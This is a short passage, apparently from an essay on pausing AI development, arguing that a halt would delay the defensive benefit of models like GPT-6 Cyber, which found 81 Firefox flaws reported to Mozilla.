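The harm from a halt would also take time to build up. If OpenAI's pause delayed GPT-6 Cyber by two weeks, Mozilla waited two extra weeks to learn about the 81 Firefox flaws that the model found. In a two-year halt that began before GPT-6 Cyber, both Mozilla and attackers would have had only older models to search for those flaws and any that later models would have found.
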